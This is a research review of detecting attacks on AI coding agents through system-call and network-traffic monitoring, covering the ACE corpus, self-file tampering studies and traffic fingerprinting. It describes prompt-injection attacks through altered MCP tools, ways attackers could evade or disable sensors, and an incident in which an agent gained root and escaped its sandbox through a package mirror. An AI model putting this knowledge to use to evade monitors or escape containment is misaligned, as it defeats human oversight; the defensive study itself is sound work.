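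Combining sensors can reduce the number of false alerts if the operator investigates only when both raise an alert. Suppose a host detector and a network detector each have the rates in the first row of the table. If their errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That leaves about 25 false alerts and 6.4 true ones on average, so about one alert in five is true. However, the pair misses 36% of attacks, compared with 20% for one detector. The errors also may not be independent, since installing an unfamiliar package could raise both scores at once. The more often harmless work like this triggers both detectors, the closer the number of false alerts gets to the original 500.

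### How host and network sensors fail

An attacker can defeat a detector by disguising the attack or by disabling the detector. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* that a host sensor records so much that attacks are hard to disguise, but an attacker who takes over the machine can often switch the sensor off or make it report false data. They add that a network sensor on separate equipment keeps working after the host is compromised, but attacks are easier to disguise from it because it records only the traffic that reaches it.

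Host-based and network-based sensors both usually fail open, meaning that activity continues unmonitored when the sensor crashes. An overloaded network sensor can't easily cut the connection until it recovers, because many machines may share that connection. But an operator who runs one container per session can pause the container when its sensor stops, and lose only that session's work.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed placing the monitor in a third position, the software that runs a virtual machine. The monitor can then read the machine's memory from outside, and the software can suspend the machine if the monitor fails. Memory contains bytes rather than named files and processes, so the monitor needs to know how the guest kernel arranges its data to interpret them. An attacker who controls that kernel can rearrange the data to mislead the monitor. Some checks would still work, such as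 searching memory for known malicious code.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the value of a control that doesn't depend on the host. An agent gained root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and later the same day a second agent did so independently. OpenAI says its outbound network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet. With root, the agent could have interfered with any sensor inside the virtual machine, but it would have needed a further break-in to interfere with a log of the blocked attempt on a separate firewall. The network controls did allow access to the package mirror, however, and the agent got out through it.

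Sensors of different kinds can still fail together. If a kernel sensor and a packet sensor on the virtual network interface run on the same host, an agent that escapes its sandbox and gains root there can disable both. If both sensors send their records to one log server, that server is another single point of failure. An operator who wants independent evidence should keep at least one network sensor on a different machine from the sandboxes, with its own login and storage.

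Separate records also make it easier to notice when a sensor has stopped. If a firewall logs a new connection from a sandbox and the host log contains no matching network call, the host sensor has probably lost records or been disabled. This check can't catch an agent that disables the host sensor and then only reads and changes local files, because the firewall has no connection to log.

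## Controlled experiments with system-call evidence

Two experiments in 2026 examined how often attacks and ordinary work look alike in sensor data, and their conclusions seem to conflict. King and colleagues recommend system calls as a standard input to agent security. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary host detectors either flagged a great deal of harmless work or could evaluate only some of the attacks.

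### The ACE corpus

King and colleagues built a collection of 4,047 sessions called ACE, for Agent Cross-Layer Evidence. In each session, Claude Code worked on a task in a fresh container, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Half the sessions lasted less than nine seconds. The researchers kept each session's system-call log and its application-layer evidence, which consists of the transcript and the list of tools that any MCP servers offered.

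The corpus has 12 types of attack and 17 threat models. Most threat models pair one type of attack with one way of delivering it, such as a shell command hidden in a file that the agent reads. The broadest covers all 12 types and accounts for just under half of the sessions. Its attacks arrive through MCP servers that the researchers made by altering 31 real ones.

An attack can fail, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding which sessions to count. For nearly every attack they wrote a test that searches the recorded evidence for the attack's effect. For a stolen credential, the test might require an `openat` call on the credentials file followed by a `sendto` call to the attacker's address. The corpus then divides as follows:

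| Sessions | What happened | How the scoring treats them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,358 | The attack left the expected evidence | Attack |
| 1,225 | There was no attack | Harmless |
| 1,002 | The agent never used the altered tool or file | Harmless |
| 396 | The agent used it, but the expected evidence didn't appear | Excluded |
| 66 | The agent used it, but this kind of attack leaves no evidence in either log | Harmless |

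The labels depend on the sensors, so a detector is not penalised for missing an attack that neither log could record, such as a message hidden in the spaces between words. The tests for 70 of the 141 attack designs also use only system calls, which could favour detectors that read system calls.

King and colleagues checked for this bias by scoring only the 239 attacks whose main evidence was at least partly in the application log. On unfamiliar attacks, the fine-tuned language models and the neural networks for tables still did better with system calls. When the researchers counted 356 of the 396 excluded sessions as attacks, the trained detectors' AUROC changed by between −0.045 and +0.010. Also counting 810 of the 1,002 sessions with unused attacks lowered it by 0.08 to 0.18, but malicious code that never runs makes no system calls to detect.

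The agent refused to follow the instructions in three of the threat models, so there were no successful attacks under those models. A more capable or more compliant agent might have carried out a different set of attacks.

### Results on known and unfamiliar attacks

The researchers compared ten detectors of four kinds:

- AdaBoost and XGBoost combine many small decision trees.
- TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on tables of data. They read the labelled sessions as context and need no further training.
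- Three Qwen3 language models acted as judges, also without further training. Their prompt contained descriptions of common attacks and 14 labelled sessions.
- Three smaller language models, among them Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, received extra training (fine-tuning) on ACE.

The decision trees and the table networks received only numbers, 57 from the system calls and 29 from the application layer. These included how often each call occurred, the ratio of writes to reads and how many outside addresses the session contacted, but not file names or the addresses themselves. The language models received text. For system calls, the text was a short summary with the counts, the IP addresses contacted and the paths used in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files.

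In the easier of two tests, every type of attack appeared in the training data. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.988 there with both kinds of evidence. For the harder test, the researchers grouped the 12 types into seven families, removed one family from the training data, tested the detectors on it, and repeated this for each family. The harder test is closer to what an operator faces, and it produced these average AUROCs:

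| Detector | Application layer | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
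| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

Every detector scored higher with system calls, either alone or combined with the application layer, than with the application layer alone. Adding system calls to the application layer raised XGBoost's score by 0.147 (95% interval 0.083 to 0.217). Adding the application layer to system calls clearly helped only four of the ten detectors and clearly hurt one, Llama.

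The six language models still scored higher with system calls than with the application layer when King and colleagues left out the 1,176 sessions in which the application layer lacks the user's first prompt. Those missing prompts alone therefore don't explain the difference.

Llama's fall from 0.922 to 0.791 is odd, because the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B did best with both kinds of evidence. King and colleagues suggest that Llama learned details of the application log that didn't carry over to other families. They trained each model only once per test, so some of the difference could be luck.

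The Qwen3 judges' scores depended heavily on their prompts. When the prompts included neither attack descriptions nor examples, all three judges scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on the held-out families, whatever evidence they were given. They were cheap to run, at about $288 for more than 211,000 verdicts. Much stronger models are now available, so these scores probably understate what an untrained judge could do.

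### Which attacks leave evidence in system calls

The averages hide large differences between attacks. The next table gives the mean AUROC of the ten detectors for each type of attack. These figures come from the easier test, in which the detectors had trained on other examples of the same attack.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Application layer | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting a shell command | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
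| Reading credentials directly | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Exfiltrating data silently through logging | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Exhausting the machine's resources | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with a tool's input format | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Hiding instructions in a tool's description | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
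| Injecting a reference into retrieved text | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Making the agent write an unrequested file | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Redirecting data to another address | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Persisting over several stages | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |

Exfiltration through logging shows the value of host evidence most clearly. A tampered tool reads a credentials file, copies the contents into a log, and then returns the result the agent asked for. The transcript contains a normal request and answer, because neither the read nor the write passes through the model. But both require system calls on the host that the untampered tool would not make.

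In retrieval-reference injection, the attacker plants text in a document that the agent retrieves, and the text changes what the agent writes. The agent makes the same system calls to open and read the document whether or not it contains planted text, but the transcript contains both the planted text and the altered answer. The detectors still scored 0.703 from system calls alone. Perhaps the planted text sometimes changed how much work the agent did, but the study doesn't establish whether it did.

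For manipulated preferences, neither kind of evidence reached 0.75 alone, but the two together reached 0.834. That result is based on only 29 attacks, and the result for poisoned audit logs on only 11, so small differences between rows mean little. The difference for logging is much more reliable because it is large (0.39) and based on 244 attacks.

### What the detectors picked up

Llama's AUROC of 0.922 is the highest in the harder test, but it depended partly on IP addresses and temporary file paths, which an attacker could change. When King and colleagues replaced most of these in the summaries with placeholders and trained Llama again, its AUROC fell to 0.759, with a 95% interval of 0.686 to 0.836. When they used the placeholders only during the test, it fell to 0.620.

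The 0.759 is almost the same as XGBoost's 0.750, and XGBoost never received names. About 0.75 is therefore a better estimate of how well the counts alone work against an unfamiliar attack. Names can be legitimate evidence, since a connection to a strange address should make an analyst suspicious. But one team wrote all of ACE's attacks, and similar names may recur across families in a way they wouldn't across real attackers.

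The order of the calls was nearly useless. Four neural networks trained on the raw stream of calls scored between 0.517 and 0.578 on held-out families, while a fifth, given the short summary, scored 0.836. The lowest-scoring network learned the usual order of calls from harmless sessions and flagged departures from it, a modern version of the method that Forrest and colleagues proposed in 1996.

The Qwen3 judges also averaged lower with the full log in order (0.583) than with the summary (0.669). A stronger model might make better use of a full log, which contains file names and arguments that the summary omits.

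Falco's default rules failed because at least one of them matched in every session. King and colleagues converted every default rule that their logs could support and applied it to the recorded calls. Falco usually alerts on any match, so it would have caught every attack but also flagged every harmless session. The AUROC of 0.572 is based instead on how many different rules matched in each session. By attack type, it ranged from 0.42 for persistence to 0.78 for resource exhaustion.

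The rule for reading sensitive files matched in every session, harmless or malicious. Claude Code starts `bash` to run commands, opens `/etc/passwd` while loading libraries and writes hidden temporary files, and the default rules treat all three as suspicious. A rule for connections to unusual ports was more selective, matching in 4.6% of harmless and 13.4% of malicious sessions. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes the same problem on customers' Windows machines, where rules written for intruders blocked coding agents whose work mostly seemed harmless.

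Falco's developers have begun to write rules for agents. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* presents an experimental set of rules that checks each tool call before it runs. One rule denies access to `~/.ssh`, where login keys are kept, without blocking every shell. But the rules apply to the command the agent submits, not to the system calls that follow. If the agent compiles a program and runs it as `./main`, the rules can't check what the program does. Grasso gives no detection rates.

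### False alarms at a working threshold

AUROC doesn't tell an operator how many alerts to expect. King and colleagues report true- and false-positive rates at set thresholds for one part of ACE, the altered MCP servers, with 731 successful attacks and 1,140 other sessions:

| Detector | Evidence | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's `mcp-scanner` | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
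| Qwen3-80B | Both layers | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| TabPFN | Both layers | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| XGBoost | Both layers | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System calls | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Before the agent runs, Cisco's scanner checks the descriptions that a server advertises. Of the 82 malicious designs in this part of the corpus, 52 changed the server's behavior but not its descriptions, so the scanner had nothing to detect. It also missed reworded versions of phrases that its rules search for.

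The other detectors had trained on, or received examples of, the same families of attack, so their rates are closer to a best case. Even at these rates, false alarms would be a burden. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 27 of Llama's alerts would be correct. Qwen3-80B also gave many sessions the same confidence, so no threshold kept its false alarms below 5% while catching more than 0.7% of the attacks.

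In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the same effect with detectors that read tool-call logs. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Most operators should expect a far lower share of attacks than that. The proportion of correct alerts also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on what share of the harmless sessions in the test resembled attacks.

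### Attacks on an agent's own files

Chen and colleagues studied changes to an agent's own memory, instructions and configuration. These changes are harder for host detectors to judge because the agent has permission to change many of these files and often has good reason to. The researchers listed 23 combinations of target, kind of change and size of change, from replacing a whole file to altering up to four bytes.

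They then collected 55 attack runs. In 35 of them, they planted text in a user message, a file or a tool's output, and the model made the harmful change itself. In the other 20, they deleted, renamed or locked files directly from the agent's account, assuming an attacker already controlled the agent. These 20 runs test whether a detector recognises the change, not whether a model would make it.

The harmless runs covered coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance. The researchers used 176 for training and kept 60 to measure false alarms. In 32 of the 60, the agent changed at least one of its own files.

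| Detector | Attacks caught, of those it could judge | False alarms, all harmless runs | False alarms, harmless runs that changed the agent's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 32 of 32 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 21 of 32 |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 32 of 32 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 27 of 27 |
| Size and timing, one profile | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 32 |
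| Size and timing, profile per workload | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 |
| Decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 |

Among the harmless runs, AIDE flagged exactly those that changed one of the agent's files. It detected changes accurately but could not tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Falco behaved similarly because the researchers had written its rule to report changes to these files by the agent's account. Neither tool used the vendor's default settings, so this experiment does not show how Falco's own rules would have performed.

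STIDE, the sequence detector from the 1990s, also flagged 26 of the 28 harmless runs in which the agent left its own files alone. Its threshold was strict, since a single unfamiliar sequence of six calls raised an alarm. But there may be no good threshold for work as varied as an agent's. The sequence network in ACE had an AUROC of 0.517, which measures performance across all thresholds and is close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

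UNICORN, which compares whole provenance graphs, couldn't process 14 of the attack runs and 13 of the harmless ones. Of the harmless runs it did process, it flagged all 27 that changed the agent's files and 8 of the 20 that didn't.

The remaining detectors raised far fewer false alarms, but they can classify only attacks that write to a file and leave a usable record of the change in its size. This excludes 32 of the 55 attacks, including the deletions and permission changes. The decision tree caught 15 attacks, which is 65% of those it could classify but 27% of the total. Because the sample is small, the tree's 95% intervals are wide, from 42% to 90% for attacks caught and from 0% to 13% for false alarms.

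Fitting a separate profile to each of the four kinds of work caught only one more attack than using a single shared profile, and raised seven false alarms instead of ten. With so few runs, a difference of three false alarms could be chance. The reason to try separate profiles is that the kinds of work differ a great deal. Operations agents changed an average of 2.1 of their own files per session, while coding agents changed 0.15. But splitting the data leaves each profile with only 35 to 51 training runs, and any file or type of change missing from those runs triggers an alarm.

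### Who changed the file, and why

Provenance was more useful for tracing what led to a change than for telling whether the change was malicious. Chen and colleagues compared 21 pairs of runs, each consisting of an attack and a harmless run. In 13 pairs, the outside text reached the agent through a file, so the provenance graph could in principle link the reading of that file to the later write. The graph contained this link in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 harmless runs.

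In the other eight pairs, the text arrived in a user message or over the network, so the graph had no file to link. Where there was a file, the graph identified its writer every time, but the same kind of chain appeared whether the agent was following planted instructions or doing its job. The graph would be very useful to an investigator who already knows that a file is bad, but it is nearly useless as an alarm.

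Preventive controls were no more selective. Linux's immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock each stopped all six ways of altering `MEMORY.md`, but they also blocked an approved update. Making the file read-only stopped three of the six, and giving ownership to the root account stopped a fourth.

Backups solved only part of the problem. Copies stored under a separate account survived an attack that destroyed every backup the agent could reach, and the researchers restored the damaged files in all eight further attacks they tried. However, someone still has to decide that a restore is necessary and choose a copy from before the attack. Restoring it also discards any legitimate changes made since that copy was made.

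### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. King and colleagues mostly report AUROC, whereas Chen and colleagues report the attacks caught and false alarms at one threshold. A detector that answers only yes or no gives many attacks and harmless runs the same score. Counting each tie as half a pair, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2},$$

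where TPR and FPR are its true- and false-positive rates. On this scale, AIDE scores 0.71 and Falco 0.72. STIDE scores 0.52, almost exactly the result of the sequence network in ACE. The decision tree scores 0.80 and the size-and-timing detector with separate profiles 0.88, similar to the better results in ACE's harder test.

Those last two scores cover only 23 attacks. The size-and-timing detector's score falls from 0.88 to 0.62 if the 32 attacks it couldn't classify count as misses. AIDE's score is also inflated, because it falls to 0.47 when the only harmless runs in the comparison are those that changed the agent's files.

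Differences between the attacks explain more of the gap. Most attacks in ACE make a session do extra work, such as reading credentials or starting many processes, which produces extra system calls. Chen and colleagues studied changes that the agent might legitimately make, which may produce no extra calls. ACE does include poisoned memory files, but the file only delivers the attack, and the detector has to find the theft or command that follows rather than the change to the file.

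Differences in labelling widen the gap. ACE counts an attack only if the logs contain its effect. For attacks that the model carried out, Chen and colleagues judged whether the resulting memory or settings were malicious. Most of their detectors never received the text that this judgement depended on, so a detector could be marked wrong for missing an attack whose record matched that of a harmless update.

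ACE also had an advantage in training data. Its trained detectors learned from hundreds of labelled attacks, even with one attack family held out. AIDE, Falco, STIDE, UNICORN and the size-and-timing detectors learned from no attacks, and the supervised detectors learned from at most 23. Despite so few examples, the decision tree and FIGS raised the fewest false alarms in the self-state study.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Generic rules and sequence profiles perform badly in both, although only King and colleagues tested rules exactly as a vendor supplies them. Detectors that learn from measurements of a session or a change perform better. Operators worried about stolen credentials or runaway processes have good reason to collect system calls, but to detect a poisoned memory file they will also need the file's text and the user's request.

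### Staged attacks and attackers who adapt

Both studies used staged attacks, and the staging affects the traces. ACE used fake credentials and sent all outside traffic to a server that accepted every connection. Behind a real firewall, some of the same attacks would produce failed `connect` calls and no `sendto`, so a detector trained on ACE might be tuned to the wrong pattern. Chen and colleagues used one lightweight agent in virtual machines, and they expect the general problem to carry over to containers, but not the measured rates.

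Success on one collection of attacks may not carry over to another. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of agent attacks and tested them on a second. None beat chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. Their detectors read tool calls, so the result doesn't apply directly to system calls. In ACE, three of four detectors stayed above 0.75 on sessions from a different agent, but the same team had staged those attacks too.

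Both studies also judged sessions only after they ended. This suits an audit, but the alert comes too late to prevent the theft of a key. The median session in ACE lasted under nine seconds, so a detector there would have to decide within a few seconds to stop anything. Neither study measured how early in a session its detectors could have decided.

No attacker in either study adapted to the sensor. In ACE, typical harmless and malicious sessions had similar counts and differed mostly in their extreme values. An attacker who knew this could read one file instead of hundreds, or spread the work over several sessions. Against the size-and-timing detector, an attacker could pad a harmful note to the usual length and wait for the usual time. Most of this research does not test such attackers. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations and found only one that did.

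Neither experiment compared host monitoring with network monitoring. ACE's system-call evidence includes `connect`, `sendto` and the number of outside addresses, so some of its value may come from information that a network sensor could also collect. King and colleagues didn't score those calls separately or record packets outside the container, so their results show what host evidence adds to the application log, but not what it would add to a log of the same session's network traffic.

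## Controlled experiments with network traffic

Experiments on agents' network traffic have addressed three questions: whether an agent is running, what task it is doing, and whether the task is harmful. King and colleagues tested only the third with system calls. Many of the researchers who used network traffic studied what an eavesdropper could learn. Their results also matter to operators, because a network sensor that doesn't decrypt traffic has the same evidence as an eavesdropper, mainly the size, direction and timing of packets.

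### Is an agent running, and which one?

Websites are in the best position to recognize agents. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website and recorded visits by people, three conventional crawlers and six web agents, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A decision tree using request timing, TLS handshakes, HTTP headers and behavior on the page identified the type of visitor with 100% accuracy.

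A network sensor outside a sandbox would have much less to work with. The website decrypts its visitors' requests, so it can read the headers, and its pages ran a script that logged clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. The Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical network settings, and Kang and colleagues told them apart by their mouse movements and key presses. After only three requests, the classifier's F1 score was just over 60%. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate and reaches 100% only if both do:

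$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{true-positive rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{true-positive rate}}$$

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that three detectors designed to sort a website's visitors into humans and bots classified between 30% and 39% of AI agents as human. Adding a separate category for agents solved this problem, and five measurements of browser behavior were enough for an F1 of at least 0.99. The clues came from the software that operates the browser, not from the agent's decisions, so a change in that software could remove them. Detection still worked when agents replayed real people's mouse movements, because the software triggered the clicks through code.

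Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, relied on encrypted traffic alone. They chose 50 popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and tools, and wrote 150 prompts for each. A program entered the prompts in a browser while a packet recorder captured the browser's traffic. Their system, AgentPrint, divides each recording into 1,800 time windows and counts the packets and bytes in each direction in every window. A neural network then predicts which GPT produced those counts. Its F1 scores were:

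| Traffic used | Only the 50 known GPTs | Unknown GPTs included |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the browser sent and received | 0.866 | 0.848 |
| Only the connection to the service | 0.824 | 0.812 |

The results are strong for a choice among 50 agents, but the conditions were favourable. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs that used no tools, discarded text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters, and assumed that the user did nothing else online at the time. The classifier performed worst on general-purpose agents that mainly return text. The test with unknown GPTs added only 428 recordings, compared with 7,311 of known ones.

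AgentPrint also records a different part of the path from the one a sandbox operator would monitor. The GPTs' tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings contain the user's conversation with the agent but not the agent's own requests to other services. Traffic leaving a sandbox consists mostly of those requests. The F1 of 0.866 is good evidence that agents differ in their traffic, but not of how well a sensor at a sandbox's edge would identify them.

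### Which model, and what task?

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts to ten language models, 100 times each. A classifier identified the model from the encrypted packets with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The most informative features were bursts, which are unbroken series of packets in one direction. In a smaller comparison, measurements of bursts alone gave 94.2% accuracy and all 168 measurements gave 95.7%, but the total volume and direction of traffic gave only 30.2%.

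The bursts were informative because the server sent each piece of text as soon as the model generated it. Packet sizes therefore depended on how the model divided its text, and the gaps between packets depended on its speed. All the models were small (3 to 15 billion parameters) and ran on the researchers' own server. A commercial service that handles many users at once may have less regular timing.

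The type of prompt was harder to identify among six categories, which included summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. On prompts that the classifier hadn't trained on, response traffic gave 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives 76.7%. Request traffic alone gave 51.7%. Part of the signal in the requests was length, since the median encrypted request ranged from 78 bytes in one category to 1,388 in another, but a user could obscure this difference by making a prompt longer.

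In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a single topic. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across thresholds. Guessing would score about 50%. Their best classifiers scored above 97% on 17 models, but only 71% to 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

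McDonald and Bar Or also estimated precision for a setting where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, the estimate was 100% at a threshold that caught a fifth of the target conversations. The published figures imply that each test contained only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, which is too few to support that estimate. None of them caused a false alarm, but a single false alarm would have reduced the estimate to about 4%. A test of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of one in 800, at which only about 1.5% of alerts would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting the result cautiously.

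Tasks that involve several agents leave more traffic to analyse. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of two to five agents work on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs and reviewing contracts. From the agents' encrypted exchanges with their model, the researchers could identify the kind of task with about 85% accuracy, and 90.7% at best. When they removed all measurements of size and volume, leaving mainly timing and the pattern of exchanges, accuracy was still between 54% and 59%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

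None of these experiments used a coding agent in a sandbox. The ANT dataset, which Li and colleagues collected, comes much closer. They ran Claude Code with three different models, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Qwen Code with Qwen3.6-Plus. Each run had its own network namespace, and the researchers recorded every packet entering or leaving it, along with the agent's log. The 20 tasks fall into five scenarios:

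| Scenario | Tasks | Runs | Runs in the test set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on code and data | 4 | 516 | 35 | Fixing a bug in a real repository |
| Answering general questions | 6 | 1,014 | 72 | Combining facts from several web pages |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 5 | 853 | 60 | Checking a claim against published papers |
| Operating applications | 2 | 315 | 22 | Using a shopping site |
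| Cybersecurity misuse | 3 | 416 | 20 | Attacking a web application |

Li and colleagues then tested 13 existing traffic classifiers, which received packet sizes, directions and times but not IP addresses. The best, NetMamba, identified the right scenario in 72.7% of test runs, and the worst did so in 43.1%. A classifier that always answered "general questions" would be right 34.4% of the time. The classifiers often confused scenarios that require similar work. Over a third of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were labelled as general questions, since both tasks involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

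Much of the information was in the agent's connection to its model. Eight classifiers retrained on that connection alone were on average 5.6 percentage points more accurate, perhaps because there was less irrelevant traffic. Without the connection, accuracy fell by 4.3 points. An operator who excludes traffic to the model's provider from monitoring because it is permitted and constant would therefore lose useful evidence.

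Identifying individual steps was harder still. The researchers divided the runs into short segments, used a language model to label them from the agents' logs, and sorted the labels into 47 groups. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for always answering "search". One difficulty is that Claude Code's web search runs on the model provider's servers and produces little traffic of its own, whereas fetching a page produces a DNS lookup and a download. Some of the steps that matter most to a security team were also rare. The test set contained only five exploit attempts and eight attempts to probe a sandbox, too few to show whether they can be detected from traffic.

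### Is the task harmful?

ANT's misuse scenario has three tasks. In one, the agent writes code for techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. In another, it tries to break out of a restricted Python environment. In the third, it attacks OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web application used for security training. Li and colleagues left out runs in which the agent only refused.

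All 13 classifiers had an accuracy above 0.900 at separating misuse from harmless work, yet seven of them caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Both can be true because the test set has 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Classifier | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
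| Always answering "harmless" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 189 | 0.904 |
| AWF | 3 | 17 | 3 | 186 | 0.904 |
| TFusion | 6 | 14 | 0 | 189 | 0.933 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 3 | 2 | 187 | 0.976 |

AWF is no more accurate than a program that never raises an alert. TrafficFormer has the same counts as TFusion. Deep Fingerprinting is far better than both, although its accuracy is only 0.043 higher. For misuse this rare, the true- and false-positive rates are much more informative than accuracy.

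The TFusion, TrafficFormer, NetMamba and YaTC classifiers detected nearly all the attacks on the web application but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape the Python environment. In those two tasks, the harm is mostly in text that encryption hides.

Those four classifiers classify each connection separately and then combine the results, in three cases by majority vote. A few unusual connections don't change the outcome of a majority vote if most look normal. Deep Fingerprinting and the seven other methods originally developed to identify websites process the whole run as one sequence. Several of them, including Tik-Tok and ARES, did relatively well on all three misuse tasks. Repeated attempts to get around a restriction may be visible in the whole sequence even if no single connection is suspicious. But AWF also processes whole runs, so that alone isn't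 enough to do well.

Even the good results don't establish that traffic reveals harmful intent. Every run of the three misuse tasks counts as malicious and every run of the other 17 as harmless, so a classifier only has to recognise the task. A harder test would include security staff scanning their own site with permission, because their traffic could look the same as an attacker's.

The classifiers were therefore worse at judging an agent's purpose than at recognising the agent, although this is hard to see from the accuracy figures. Deep Fingerprinting detected misuse more accurately than any classifier named the scenario, but high accuracy is easier to reach on a yes-or-no question when 90% of the answers are "no". NetMamba allows a fairer comparison because it attempted both tasks on the same runs. It was the best at naming the scenario, but it caught only five of the 20 malicious runs.

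The test is also too small to show whether any classifier would be practical. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 13 of Deep Fingerprinting's alerts would be correct. Its 85% true-positive rate is based on 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 97%. TFusion raised no false alarms on 189 harmless runs, but a classifier with a 1.5% false-positive rate would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. With that false-positive rate and TFusion's 30% true-positive rate, only one alert in 50 would be correct if one run in 1,000 were malicious.

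### Traffic between agents

When several agents work together, a monitor can check who communicates with whom instead of trying to identify the task. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, demonstrate this in a simulation. A coordinating agent sends subagents to explore a grid and assembles a map from their reports. The monitor stores the messages in a traffic matrix, where the entry for messages from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is

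$$A(i,j) = v + u\sqrt{-1}.$$

Here $v$ is the number of messages delivered and $u$ is the number that failed. An entry of $40 + 3\sqrt{-1}$ means that 40 messages arrived and 3 failed. Keeping the failures is sensible because agents often retry or abandon requests, and a burst of failures may deserve attention.

The researchers compared four arrangements. In the simplest, subagents communicate only with the coordinator, so every matrix entry outside the first row and column should be zero, and a message between two subagents would stand out. With a chain of command, a different set of entries should be zero. If agents relay messages for one another, exchanges between subagents are normal, and the monitor needs one matrix for the original sender and final recipient and another for each step of the route.

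The simulation shows that a matrix can make a known communication structure easy to check. Tsoukatos and colleagues did not stage attacks or measure detection or false-alarm rates. Their baseline agents followed simple rules instead of using a language model. A compromised subagent that sent harmful instructions through its usual coordinator would still leave every forbidden entry in the matrix at zero.

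### How the results might change in deployment

Li and colleagues trained and tested ANT's classifiers on the same 20 tasks. The dataset contains 659 distinct problems, with almost five runs of each on average, and they split it by run, so the same problem could appear in both training and testing. They also didn't test the classifiers on a type of misuse left out of the training data. When King and colleagues did this for system calls, XGBoost did clearly worse, and traffic classifiers could plausibly suffer a similar loss.

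Smaller changes also reduce accuracy considerably. Pouryousef and colleagues trained classifiers on teams whose agents all communicated directly and tested them on teams with a central planner, and vice versa. Accuracy at identifying the task fell from 83% to 52%. In a separate experiment on identifying models, adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced it to between 75% and 89%.

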